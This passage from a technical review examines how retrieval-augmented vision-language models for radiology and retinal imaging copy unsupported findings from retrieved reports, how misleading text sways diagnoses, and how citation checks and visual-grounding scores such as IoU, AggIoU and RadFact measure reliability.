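In the running example, the pneumonia counts as a retrieval-induced hallucination because it is in the draft and a retrieved report but not in the reference. The cardiomegaly doesn't count, even if the model copied it, because it is also in the reference. The right-sided effusion is false but counts as correct because CheXbert labels don't record the side, so the measured rate misses findings copied with the wrong side.

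The definition can also count a coincidence as copying. The model might have misread a shadow as pneumonia even without the three retrieved reports, one of which happens to mention pneumonia.

To estimate how often this happens, Idoko and colleagues took the image-only drafts and compared them with the reports that the search would have returned. The model had never seen those reports, so any overlap was accidental. In 18% of the studies, the draft had an unsupported finding that also appeared in them. Subtracting this from the observed rates gives

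ordinary retrieval: 0.76 − 0.18 = 0.58
mismatched reports: 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.80

About 58% of drafts therefore had a retrieval-induced hallucination beyond what chance would explain. The subtraction is approximate because drafts written with retrieval mention more diseases, which gives them more chances to overlap by accident. It also doesn't show which findings the model copied.

### Sentences copied from other patients' reports

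Comparing the wording gives more direct evidence. Idoko and colleagues searched for copied runs of eight or more words and found at least one in 95% of drafts written with ordinary retrieval, in all drafts written with mismatched reports, and in none of the image-only drafts. The median length of a draft's longest copied run was 17 words, and the longest run overall was 70 words.

Some of these runs could be stock phrases that are true of both patients. The image-only drafts don't rule this out, because a general-purpose model may use radiologists' stock phrases only when it has just read some. But the published examples clearly describe someone else. One draft includes "right breast is absent", another "a large thyroid goiter as seen on prior CT", and a third the exact position of a catheter.

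CheXbert has no label for a goitre or a missing breast, so neither sentence would affect F1 or the measured hallucination rate. A doctor who read them might order an unnecessary thyroid scan or record an operation the patient never had.

### Why normal X-rays retrieve abnormal reports

The test set contained 28 studies with no disease label. For 24 of them, at least one of the three retrieved reports described a disease. Idoko and colleagues attribute this to the search model's similarity measure, which depends more on anatomy and on how the X-ray was taken than on disease.

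The mix of patients in the collection probably matters as much. If 28% of the stored studies were normal, as in the test set, three reports picked at random would all be normal only 0.28³ ≈ 2% of the time, and about 27 of the 28 normal patients would get at least one abnormal report. The search did slightly better than random selection, but it is hard to avoid retrieving abnormal reports for normal patients when the collection has few normal studies. A hospital could reduce the problem by storing more normal reports.

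Small hospitals may find this difficult. Idoko and colleagues point out that retrieval appeals to clinics with few radiologists because it needs no retraining, but these clinics may have only a few hundred past reports to search. Errors that invent a disease would also harm healthy patients most.

### Filtering the retrieved reports

Idoko and colleagues had designed a module to weight each retrieved report by its X-ray's similarity score, but their results suggested that the score carries too little information to weight reports or to decide which ones to discard. The best match had an average similarity of 0.944 when retrieval caused a hallucination and 0.941 when it didn't. When they divided the studies into four groups from least to most similar, the hallucination rates were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%.

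They then compared this with filtering by disease agreement, defined as

agreement = diseases in both reports / diseases in either report

In the running example, a retrieved report that mentions only pneumonia has an agreement of 0/3 with the patient's diseases, so a filter would remove it. A report that mentions an effusion, cardiomegaly and pneumonia has an agreement of 2/3 and would probably stay. The model could still copy the mention of pneumonia from it, because the filter removes whole reports, not individual findings.

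| Filter | Reports kept | Unsupported findings left | Patient's findings covered | Normal patients with no abnormal report left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.18 | 60% | 4 of 28 |
| Most similar X-ray only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 33% | 13 of 28 |
| Agreement of at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 60% | 28 of 28 |
| Agreement of at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 47% | 28 of 28 |
| Only reports with no extra diseases | 1.28 | 0 | 27% | 28 of 28 |

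The first three columns of figures are averages per study. Requiring an agreement of at least 0.2 removed 61% of the unsupported findings without losing any of the useful ones. Keeping only the most similar X-ray removed 55% and lost nearly half of the useful ones.

Hospitals can't use this filter yet because Idoko and colleagues calculated agreement from the patient's true labels, which come from the radiologist's report. That report doesn't exist when the system writes its draft. Selecting reports that agree with the reference predictably leaves fewer findings that contradict it, so the more informative result is that coverage didn't fall.

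A working filter would have to predict the diseases from the image. Idoko and colleagues tried using the model's own image-only draft as the prediction, but the draft missed so many diseases that coverage fell to 16%. They suggest a dedicated chest X-ray classifier instead. They counted the findings in the reports each filter kept, but did not have the model write new drafts from those reports.

Some evidence from chest CT suggests that a filter based on predicted diseases can work. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* describes a system that predicts the patient's diagnoses and retrieves reports with the same profile. This system had a higher F1 than two versions that searched by embedding similarity, although those versions matched the reference wording more closely. F1 can't show whether the drafts also contained fewer unsupported findings. If the classifier predicts a disease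 that the patient doesn't have, the filter will select reports that support the mistake.

### Choosing how many reports to supply

Supplying fewer reports is a simpler precaution. *RULE* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a statistical method for choosing how many to supply. The system, from the same group as MMED-RAG, answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and eye images.

For each candidate number of reports, the researchers measure the share of wrong answers, r, on n validation questions. They then test whether the true error rate could plausibly be above a chosen limit, α. One of their two formulas for the p-value is

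p = exp(−n × h), where h = r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α))

This formula applies when r is below α. Suppose the limit α is 25% and there are 1,000 questions. If the model gets 20% wrong with three reports (r = 20%), p is about 0.0009, so using three reports would pass. If it gets 24% wrong with five, p is about 0.76, so using five would fail because the result could easily be luck. The other formula uses the binomial distribution, and the method takes the smaller of the two p-values. The method also tightens the threshold when there are more report counts to test.

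The guarantee covers only the average error rate on similar questions. An accepted number of reports can still mislead the model about individual patients.

### Answers that retrieval fixes and breaks

Xia and colleagues also measured over-reliance, which they define as answering a question incorrectly with retrieval after answering it correctly without retrieval. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 cases right from the image alone, and retrieval corrects 15 of the other 40 but introduces errors in 8 of the 60. Overall accuracy rises from 60% to 67%, so the 8 new errors are visible only if they are counted separately.

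| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without retrieval** | 52 | 8 |
| **Wrong without retrieval** | 15 | 25 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 67%. Readers of a paper that reports only this gain would not learn that retrieval replaced a right answer with a wrong one for 8 patients.

The over-reliance figure also depends on the denominator. RULE divides the number of answers that changed from right to wrong with retrieval by the number of all wrong answers, which gives 8/33 = 24% here. The MMED-RAG figures in the previous section use the number of originally right answers as the denominator, which would give 8/60 = 13%.

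In the RULE experiments, broken answers made up 47% of the wrong answers on IU-Xray and on the eye images, and 59% on MIMIC-CXR. If these figures come from the same questions as the published accuracies, they imply the following changes per 100 questions:

| | Accuracy without retrieval | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray | 75.5% | about 13 | about 11 | 77.2% |
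| Harvard-FairVLMed (eye images) | 63.0% | about 19 | about 16 | 66.2% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 75.8% | about 11 | about 19 | 67.4% |

Retrieval raised accuracy on IU-Xray by less than 2 points overall, but it also made about 11 correct answers wrong. On MIMIC-CXR, it lowered accuracy. Using the statistical method to choose the number of reports raised accuracy on MIMIC-CXR to 76.5%, just enough to make up for the loss.

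The full system also used the broken answers for preference training, as the worse answer in each pair. With both remedies, accuracy on MIMIC-CXR reached 83.9%. But GPT-4 wrote the questions from the reports, and each question covered one finding. Xia and colleagues measured only word overlap for full reports.

### Would a radiology model copy less?

The stress test by Idoko and colleagues has important limits. LLaVA-1.5 is a general-purpose model with no special training in radiology. The 400 stored studies came from only 99 patients, and a larger collection would probably contain better matches. The 100 test studies came from 27 patients. If errors on the same patient's studies have a correlation of 0.5, the test set gives about as much information as 43 independent studies, and the 76% hallucination rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. That margin is too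 small to explain the rise in hallucinations from the image-only drafts, but it makes the comparison between similarity groups very uncertain.

The chest CT system in *Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck* provides the best evidence that training can help. During training, the model received some retrieved sentences that closely matched the correct report and others from an ordinary, imperfect search. It also learned to produce a special marker when it needed retrieved text. When the marker appears, the system uses the model's next sentence as a search query, adds three retrieved sentences to the prompt, and has the model write that sentence again.

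The researchers replaced the retrieved sentences with random ones, or with descriptions of abnormalities in the wrong organ:

| Retrieved text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.502 | 0.520 | 0.480 |
| Random sentences | 0.488 | 0.501 | 0.462 |
| Abnormalities in the wrong organ | 0.485 | 0.505 | 0.462 |
| None | – | – | 0.462 |

Bad sentences cancelled the benefit of retrieval but didn't lower F1 below the score without it, whereas LLaVA-1.5 lost about four-fifths of its score. But the CT model had fewer chances to copy, because it triggered retrieval only 1.48 times per report on average, and never in 22% of reports. Inserting text after every three sentences, rather than only when the model triggered retrieval, lowered F1 to 0.453, slightly below the score without retrieval, even though the text came from an ordinary search.

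The misleading text was also fairly easy to ignore, because a sentence about the aorta has little to do with a description of the lungs. The study didn't test false sentences about the lung being described, which might be harder to ignore.

Random reports can also be much less harmful than deliberately mismatched ones. In *QuPID*, Ahn, Roh and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-Med five reports for each MIMIC-CXR study without training it further. CheXbert F1 was 0.246 with no reports, 0.259 with random ones and 0.411 with reports selected to match the patient's labels. Random reports mention common diseases that some patients will have, so copying can raise F1 by luck. An evaluator who tests only random reports could therefore conclude that a model resists bad evidence when it is copying it. Ahn and colleagues didn't count unsupported findings, so their results can't show whether LLaVA-Med resisted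 the random reports or copied them.

### When the text contradicts the image

*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested more plausible false text. A radiologist confirmed the main finding in each of 240 chest X-rays and chose a believable wrong alternative. The radiologist then rewrote the patient's earlier report, or a preliminary note on the current X-ray, to point to the wrong finding, while keeping details such as location and severity. Ten models had to choose one of 12 labels. The table shows the accuracy of five of them. The first two rows show the only two of the ten with medical or chest X-ray training.

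| Model | Image only | Misleading earlier report | Misleading note |
|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B | 35.8% | 27.1% | 20.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 31.7% | 13.3% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 15.4% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 21.7% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% | 11.2% | 11.7% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that medical training doesn't protect a model from misleading text, because the two specialised models lost an average of 17.5 percentage points of accuracy with the misleading notes, more than the commercial or the open general-purpose models did. But the specialised models also started with the highest average accuracy. They lost 52% of it on average, compared with 59% for the three commercial models and 69% for the five open general-purpose ones. Medical training may therefore help a little, but two models are too few to be sure. MedGemma lost more than half of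 its accuracy with either kind of text.

Across the ten models, misleading earlier reports changed 61% of the answers that had been right from the image alone. Not all of these changes can be attributed to the false information, because the patient's genuine earlier report also changed 28% of the answers. Some models may have been guessing, and a genuine earlier report can describe a disease that has since cleared up. When a misleading report changed an answer, the new answer was the one the report suggested 65% of the time, which is clearer evidence of copying.

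*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with irrelevant reports. In its tests on MIMIC-CXR, text influenced both general and medical models more than the image did.

Instructions can reduce the effect of misleading text. Lee and colleagues retested GPT-5.5 on 73 X-rays that it had originally labelled correctly. Telling it to treat the image as the main evidence made no clear difference. Telling it to prefer the image when the text disagreed reduced the share of wrong answers from 55% to 37% with misleading earlier reports, and from 77% to 41% with misleading notes. However, a model could improve as much by ignoring all text, and the researchers didn't check whether GPT-5.5 still used correct reports.

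In the HeteroRAG prompt for radiology and eye reports, Chen and colleagues instruct the model to use retrieved reports only for reference and comparison, not as a basis for diagnosis.

### Misleading cases in retinal imaging

The available tests on retinal images cover diagnosis rather than report writing. In *LVLM-Aware Multimodal Retrieval for RAG-Based Medical Diagnosis with General-Purpose Models*, Mazor and Hope (2025) trained two general-purpose models, Pixtral and Qwen2-VL, to use retrieved cases and then replaced those cases with random ones. On retinal photographs, Pixtral's F1 was 0.45 with random cases and 0.48 with none, while Qwen2-VL scored 0.42 in both conditions. Like the CT model, both had been trained to use retrieved text, and random cases did little harm to their scores.

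In a different test, the retrieved cases still easily changed both models' diagnoses. Mazor and Hope supplied the cases one at a time and checked whether the diagnosis changed. On a simpler set of retinal photographs, it changed for about 15% of patients. On BRSET, a Brazilian collection of eye images with 14 possible labels, it changed for 70% of patients with Pixtral and 93% with Qwen2-VL. The check doesn't need a reference diagnosis, so a clinic could run it on its own patients before relying on a retrieval system.

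## Checking statements against retrieved documents and citations

Stress tests show how far retrieved text can change a draft, but they don't show whether a particular statement has good evidence behind it. Many systems add citations so that a doctor can check. To evaluate a cited statement, you need to answer three separate questions:

1. Relevance: does the retrieved text address this patient's clinical question?
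2. Support: does the statement follow from the text?
3. Correctness: is the statement true of this patient?

Suppose a system drafts a report on a chest CT that shows a 7 mm lung nodule in a low-risk patient. It retrieves this invented guideline passage: "Solid lung nodules under 6 mm need no routine follow-up in low-risk patients. For nodules of 6 to 8 mm, repeat the CT after 6 to 12 months." These combinations matter most:

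| Relevant | Supported | Correct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The draft recommends a repeat CT after 6 to 12 months |
| Yes | Yes | No | The draft gives the size as 5 mm and recommends no follow-up |
| Yes | No | Yes | The draft adds that most nodules of this size are harmless, which is true but not in the passage |
| Yes | No | No | The draft cites the passage but recommends a repeat CT after two years |
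| No | Yes | No | The draft copies "no lung nodules" from another patient's report and cites that report |
| No | No | Yes | The search returns a passage on thyroid nodules, but the model gives the right advice from its own knowledge |

The error in the second row is the hardest to catch. The report cites the right guideline, which does say that a 5 mm nodule needs no follow-up, but the measurement is wrong. A doctor who checked only the citation would miss the mistake. HalluciGuard-Eye's graph check has the same weakness.

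### A radiology study that asked all three questions

*Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on 104 multiple-choice questions. The questions described the imaging in words and included no scans. The system searched Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed online reference, separately for each of a question's four possible answers. GPT-4o-mini summarised the evidence for and against each answer, and all 25 models read the same summary for each question before choosing an answer.

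A radiologist then judged whether the text was relevant, whether each answer agreed with it, and whether the answer was correct. Text with any wrong or off-topic content counted as irrelevant, and only 48 of the 104 questions had relevant text.

| Retrieved text | Questions | Mean accuracy without retrieval | Mean accuracy with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48 | 68% | 81% |
| Not relevant | 56 | about 66% | about 70% |
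| All | 104 | 67% | 75% |

The middle row can be calculated from the paper's other figures. Most of the improvement came from the questions with relevant text, as you would expect if the models were using that text.

However, about half of the correct answers came with text that the radiologist had judged not relevant. The models could probably have answered many of these questions without the text. If a system cited that text, the citations would not help readers check the answers. The strict standard may overstate this problem, because text with some off-topic content can still be useful. The same radiologist answered 51% of the questions correctly without help and 68% with the retrieved text.

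Wind and colleagues use "hallucination" for a wrong answer given when the model had relevant text. They report an average rate of about 9%, but they divide by all 104 questions, and this kind of error can only happen on the 48 with relevant text. Dividing by 48 gives about 20%. Individual models ranged from 2 errors on those 48 questions for OpenAI's o3 to 27 for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Under this definition, a model that hallucinated may have contradicted the text or drawn a reasonable but wrong conclusion from it. Readers can't tell which happened from the published table, because it shows whether the text was relevant and the answer correct, but not whether the text supported the answer.

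The gain from 67% to 75% was in question answering, so it doesn't show that retrieval would make reports more accurate. Each question had one right answer among four options, and someone had already described the findings. A model that drafts a report has to find the abnormalities itself and then make many statements without a list of options.

### True statements with irrelevant citations

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), a larger study outside radiology, traced evidence from the search to the finished answer. Eighteen medical experts checked answers to 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of US medical exams, using 1,924 facts that good answers would need. A retrieved passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one fact for its question.

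Only 21.8% of the top 16 retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. The models didn't reliably choose the relevant ones either. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41.3% were relevant, compared with 43.0% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The models also cited references that the search hadn't returned. The researchers checked a sample of these and couldn't verify the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's.

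Even so, most of the statements were true:

| Passage cited | GPT-4o statements that were factual | Llama-3.1-8B statements that were factual |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 97.1% | 94.0% |
| Irrelevant | 95.2% | 85.3% |

For GPT-4o, the relevance of a citation barely predicted whether the statement was true. It was a better predictor for Llama, which probably had less knowledge of its own to rely on. A difference of two percentage points is also hard to interpret because experts often disagreed about factuality. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.51 for factuality and 0.76 for the relevance of passages.

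Irrelevant passages may also have led to omissions. When the search failed to find support for a needed fact, Llama included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered the same questions without retrieval. Checking citations can't detect such omissions, because a missing statement has no citation to check.

### Does the quotation support the whole statement?

A citation to a long guideline is slow to check, so some systems quote the exact words that support each statement. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well 14 models do this. They wrote 222 questions that four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes could answer, gave every model the same retrieved sections, and checked the answers in stages:

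1. A language model picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. A program checks whether each of these sentences has a citation.
3. The program looks for the quotation in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting and for an ellipsis.
4. An LLM judge decides whether the quotation supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicts it. The judge sees only the question, the claim and the quotation.

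The table shows the share of each model's claims that passed each stage.

| Model | Has a citation | Quotation is in the source | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted its source accurately, but the quotation fully supported the claim only 37.1% of the time. An evaluator who stopped at the third stage would rate it about as highly as GPT-5.4. In the nodule example, the equivalent error would be a draft that recommends a repeat CT after 6 to 12 months for a low-risk patient with a 7 mm nodule, but quotes only "repeat the CT after 6 to 12 months." That quotation is accurate but omits which nodules the advice applies to.

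Most of the claims without full support did have a basis in the guidelines, but Opus had usually quoted too little. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Opus's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The 37.1% therefore measures how easily a reader can check the answer from the quotations provided, and the remaining 62.9% is not a hallucination rate.

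None of the four stages tests correctness. The questions were general, so there was no patient for the advice to be wrong about.

### A fixed list of permitted sources

A developer can also limit what a model may cite. *Retinal OCTA Phenotyping with LLM Reporting for Alzheimer's Disease* describes reports on OCT angiography, a scan that shows the small blood vessels of the retina. The developers drew up a fixed list of papers and specified which claims each one could support. For example, a report may cite two particular studies for reduced vessel density and a third for a less complex branching pattern. A program then extracts the citations from each finished report and compares them with the list, so it can detect an invented paper or a real one attached to the wrong measurement.

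Three language models wrote reports on nine people. They averaged between 3.00 and 3.22 out of 5 for citations, lower than for reporting the measurements correctly (3.11 to 3.56) or avoiding diagnostic claims (3.33 to 3.56). The models often failed to match claims to papers, even with a short list of permitted sources.

A report can have a perfect citation score and still cite a permitted paper for a "reduced" density that is normal. The system counts a measurement as reduced if it is more than half a standard deviation below the average of the same nine people. If the values follow a bell curve, about 31% of any group would fall below that threshold, even if everyone in it were healthy. The cited studies, by contrast, found lower values in people with Alzheimer's disease. The dataset has no diagnoses, so nobody can check how often the system labels normal values as reduced. The developers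 present it as a research tool that should not be used for diagnosis.

### Counting citations in chest X-ray drafts

*Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (Samanta, 2026) describes a system that drafts impressions for chest X-rays. It retrieves the impressions from similar patients' reports, labels them Case 1, Case 2 and so on, and writes a new impression in which each statement must be followed by the labels of its sources.

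In the published example, the X-ray shows mild atelectasis at the base of both lungs, and so do the three retrieved cases. The draft cites Cases 1 and 2 for "Mild bibasilar atelectasis" and Cases 1 and 3 for "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality." The atelectasis in Case 1 is not described as mild, so that case supports only part of the first statement.

The system's average "citation coverage," the share of expected case labels that appear somewhere in the draft, was 0.867. No step compares a statement with the case it cites, so if the draft in the example said "large right pneumothorax" and cited all three cases, its coverage would be perfect. Samanta concludes from the score that most statements "remain explicitly grounded in cited evidence." The score can't show this, though Samanta acknowledges that coverage is an imperfect proxy for factual correctness.

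Even a stricter check of support would not be enough here, because the cited cases come from other patients. The labels at least let a radiologist trace a copied finding to its source.

The system also doesn't write a draft if the best match isn't similar enough. It rejected a photograph that wasn't of a chest, but none of the X-rays in the evaluation. This filter can probably catch only gross mistakes like the photograph, because in Idoko and colleagues' stress test, the best match was about equally similar whether or not retrieval caused a hallucination. No radiologist reviewed Samanta's drafts.

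Specialist evaluations don't always cover citations. The system in *Multimodal reasoning agent for enhanced ophthalmic decision-making* (Zhuang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) retrieved passages from an ophthalmology textbook and guidelines and cited them in its diagnoses and treatment plans. Seven senior doctors rated the output for 30 patients and preferred its treatment plans to those of ophthalmology residents. They scored only the diagnoses and plans, so the results measure correctness but not whether the cited passages supported the advice.

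### No hallucinations in 100 cases

In *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2 11B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, on 100 synthetic cases. Contrast media are substances that make blood vessels and organs easier to see on a scan. Doctors need to know how much to give and which patients are at risk. With retrieval, the model also received the four most relevant passages from a small collection based on guidelines and hospital protocols.

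A radiologist who didn't know which model had written each answer found hallucinations in 8 of the 100 answers written without retrieval and in none of those written with it. In one case, the model without retrieval recommended a total dose of 5 to 10 mL for a three-year-old weighing 15 kg. With retrieval, it gave a weight-based dose of 22.5 to 30 mL.

The improvement is unlikely to be luck. Both versions answered the same 100 cases, and all eight answers that changed improved. If retrieval made no difference, the chance of all eight changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.8%.

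That doesn't mean the true rate with retrieval is zero. If a model hallucinates in a proportion p of cases, the chance of seeing no hallucinations in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A model that gives dangerous advice in 3% of cases would therefore still have a 5% chance of passing this test without an error. A hospital with 10,000 such consultations a year could see up to about 300 hallucinations. A quick approximation for the upper limit is 3/n, which also shows how large a test has to be:

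| Cases with no hallucinations | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The upper limit also assumes that the radiologist noticed every hallucination. If the radiologist caught only 80% of them, the limit for 100 cases rises to about 3.7%. Juntendo University's *How Retrieval-Augmented AI Boosts Radiology Consults While Safeguarding Patient Privacy* (2025), a press release about the study, states that the model "completely eliminated" dangerous hallucinations. That is true of the 100 test cases but overstates what they show about the model in general.

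The calculation covers only chance, and real consultations may be harder than the test. Language models drafted the cases, and two radiologists revised them to fit the guidelines that the retrieval collection drew on, so the collection probably contained the answers. Three commercial models without retrieval (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) also produced no hallucinations, which Wada and colleagues suggest is due to the controlled conditions. On average, the radiologist ranked the answers of all three above those of Llama with retrieval.

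The study also checked whether the answers were correct, but not whether they followed from the four retrieved passages. The radiologist counted an answer as a hallucination if it was clinically wrong or inconsistent with guidelines in a way that could change the patient's care, including when it missed a reason not to give the contrast agent.

### Rewriting a report that already exists

Hallucination rates are also low when a model only has to reorganise a radiologist's report. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026) used the language model gpt-oss-120B to sort the contents of German radiology reports into templates with a separate field for each type of finding. If the report contained nothing for a field, the model was supposed to write "not mentioned."

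Five radiology residents compared the results with the original reports, field by field:

| Type of report | Reports checked | Reports with unsupported content | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiography | 513 | 5 (1.0%) | 0.4% to 2.3% |
| CT | 407 | 6 (1.5%) | 0.7% to 3.2% |

Omissions were much more common than unsupported content. A radiologist examined the 50 radiography reports and 50 CT reports that differed most from the corrected versions. The main error was incomplete copying in 63 of the 100 reports and unsupported content in 4. Puttkammer and colleagues cite a similar result from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), which found that 1.47% of sentences in clinical notes contained hallucinations and 3.45% had omissions.

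These rates are weak evidence about drafts made from images, because rewriting an existing report avoids the hardest parts of the task. The source is the patient's own report, so it is always relevant, and it contains every finding the model needs. If the report reads "small left pleural effusion," the model only has to put those words in the right field. A model that drafts from an X-ray has to detect the effusion and determine its side and size without text that states them.

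The residents also checked only whether the original report supported the statements. If the radiologist had written "right" instead of "left" in that report, an accurate copy would repeat the mistake, and the residents would have had no reason to flag it.

By comparison, in Idoko and colleagues' test, 32% of the drafts that LLaVA-1.5 wrote from the X-ray alone had an unsupported finding. The gap is partly because LLaVA-1.5 is a weaker model and partly because the test compared its drafts with a report it was not given.

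## Checking statements against the image

Retrieved text can't show what is in a patient's scan, so other methods link each statement to the image. Visual grounding means marking the region that a statement describes, usually with a rectangular box. A radiologist who reads "small right pleural effusion" in a draft can look inside the box for the fluid. Researchers evaluate the boxes by comparing them with boxes that specialists have drawn.

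### Intersection over union

The basic score is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes share / total area that the two boxes cover together

Identical boxes have an intersection over union (IoU) of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. A common rule counts a predicted box as correct if its IoU is above 0.5. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this rule to chest X-rays.

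Suppose a lesion is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, an area of 800. A model draws two separate boxes inside it, each 16 by 20 with an area of 320. Each box has an IoU of 320/800 = 0.4, so both fail. The boxes count as two false alarms and the lesion counts as missed, even though together the boxes cover 640/800 = 0.8 of it.

Fecso, Morano and colleagues (2026), in *A Visual Grounding Benchmark for Retinal OCT with Multimodal Large Language Models*, designed a score called AggIoU (aggregated IoU) for this problem. For each true box, the method works as follows:

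1. It gathers every predicted box whose overlap with the true box is more than 10% of the smaller box's area.
2. It merges the gathered boxes into one shape.
3. It calculates the IoU of that shape with the true box, and counts the lesion as found if the result reaches 0.3.

In the example, AggIoU is 0.8, so the model is credited with one found lesion and no false alarms. The lower threshold of 0.3 also helps, because either box would pass on its own and merging would only remove the false alarm for the other.

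The method is lenient about boxes that are much too large. A gathered box never counts as a false alarm, even if the merged shape fails. If a scan contained a small lesion, a box for that lesion type drawn around the whole scan would miss the lesion without lowering precision.

### Locating disease in retinal OCT

Fecso and colleagues used AggIoU in RetinaGroundBench, a set of 815 OCT scans with 4,537 boxes. Two junior ophthalmologists drew the boxes and a senior retina specialist corrected them. The model receives a scan and the name of one of 13 signs of disease, such as fluid under the retina, and must mark every instance. In a separate test, it only has to answer whether the sign is present.

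The table shows averages over the 13 signs for five of the 28 models. Guessing would score 50% in the last column.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy on presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.8% | 9.9% | 13.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 55.0% | 12.4% | 18.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.8% | 14.8% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 47.9% | 16.5% | 23.7% | 67.1% |
| RetGrounder | 48.0% | 27.5% | 33.9% | 71.4% |

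InternVL3.5-30B-A3B had the highest F1 of the 27 general-purpose models. All of them have open weights and came out by the end of April 2026. The benchmark excludes commercial models, partly because hospitals can't run them on their own computers, so it doesn't measure how well the strongest current models would do.

Fecso and colleagues made RetGrounder by further training Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller general model, on OCT scans. This raised the model's F1 from 13.3% to 33.9%, and most of the gain came from training on scans marked with bounding boxes rather than on questions and answers.

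An F1 of 33.9% is less poor than it sounds, because specialists' boxes don't agree closely either. When Fecso and colleagues had 84 of the scans annotated a second time, the second set of boxes scored 41.0% against the first. RetGrounder scored 31.2% on the same scans. Some signs are hard to mark with boxes. Drusen, for example, are often small and scattered, and one person may draw a single box around a cluster where another draws several. RetGrounder scored 95.1% for macular holes, which have a clear outline, and 8.1% for hyperreflective foci, which are tiny bright spots.

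Recognising a disease and locating it were also fairly separate abilities. Qwen3.5-9B was the best model at saying whether a sign was present but one of the weaker ones at locating it. RetGrounder was 82.7% accurate on the presence of drusen, but its F1 for locating them was 28.7%. For fibrosis (scar tissue), its accuracy on presence was 50.9%, about the same as guessing, but its F1 for location was higher, at 47.5%. An evaluator therefore can't use a model's score on one task as a substitute for its score on the other.

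### Boxes in a full report

RetinaGroundBench specifies what the model should look for, whereas a model that writes a report has to identify the findings itself. MAIRA-2 (2024) was, as far as its developers know, the first chest X-ray model to write a full findings section with boxes marking the findings on the image. It writes one sentence per finding, followed by the corner coordinates of any boxes on a 100 by 100 grid.

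Bannur and colleagues designed RadFact to score boxes as well as text. A sentence counts as correct if the reference report entails it, and its boxes pass if at least half of their area lies inside the boxes of the matching reference sentences. There are two versions of the score:

grounding precision = correct sentences whose boxes pass / correct sentences with boxes
spatial precision = correct sentences whose boxes pass / all sentences with boxes

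This rule differs from IoU. In the example above, one of the small boxes would pass on its own because it lies entirely inside the lesion. RadFact's recall reverses the comparison and requires at least half of the true box to lie inside the predicted ones. One small box covers only 40% of the lesion and fails, but the two together cover 80% and pass.

| Test set | Grounding precision | Spatial precision |
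|---|---|---|
| GR-Bench (private, US hospitals) | 69% | 34% |
| PadChest-GR (Spain) | 80% | 37% |

Dividing spatial precision by grounding precision gives the percentage of sentences with boxes whose text was correct. It is about 49% on GR-Bench and 46% on PadChest-GR, so MAIRA-2 drew boxes for roughly as many unsupported findings as supported ones. On GR-Bench, more than 70% of all its sentences were correct. The sentences with boxes were less reliable than the rest, probably because they report abnormalities, while many of the others report normal findings.

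On GR-Bench, MAIRA-2's grounding recall was above 90%, much higher than its precision, which suggests that many of its boxes were too large. This may be because most of the private reports with boxes in its training data followed an earlier annotation guide, which led to fewer and larger boxes per finding.

### Well-placed boxes that don't depend on the image

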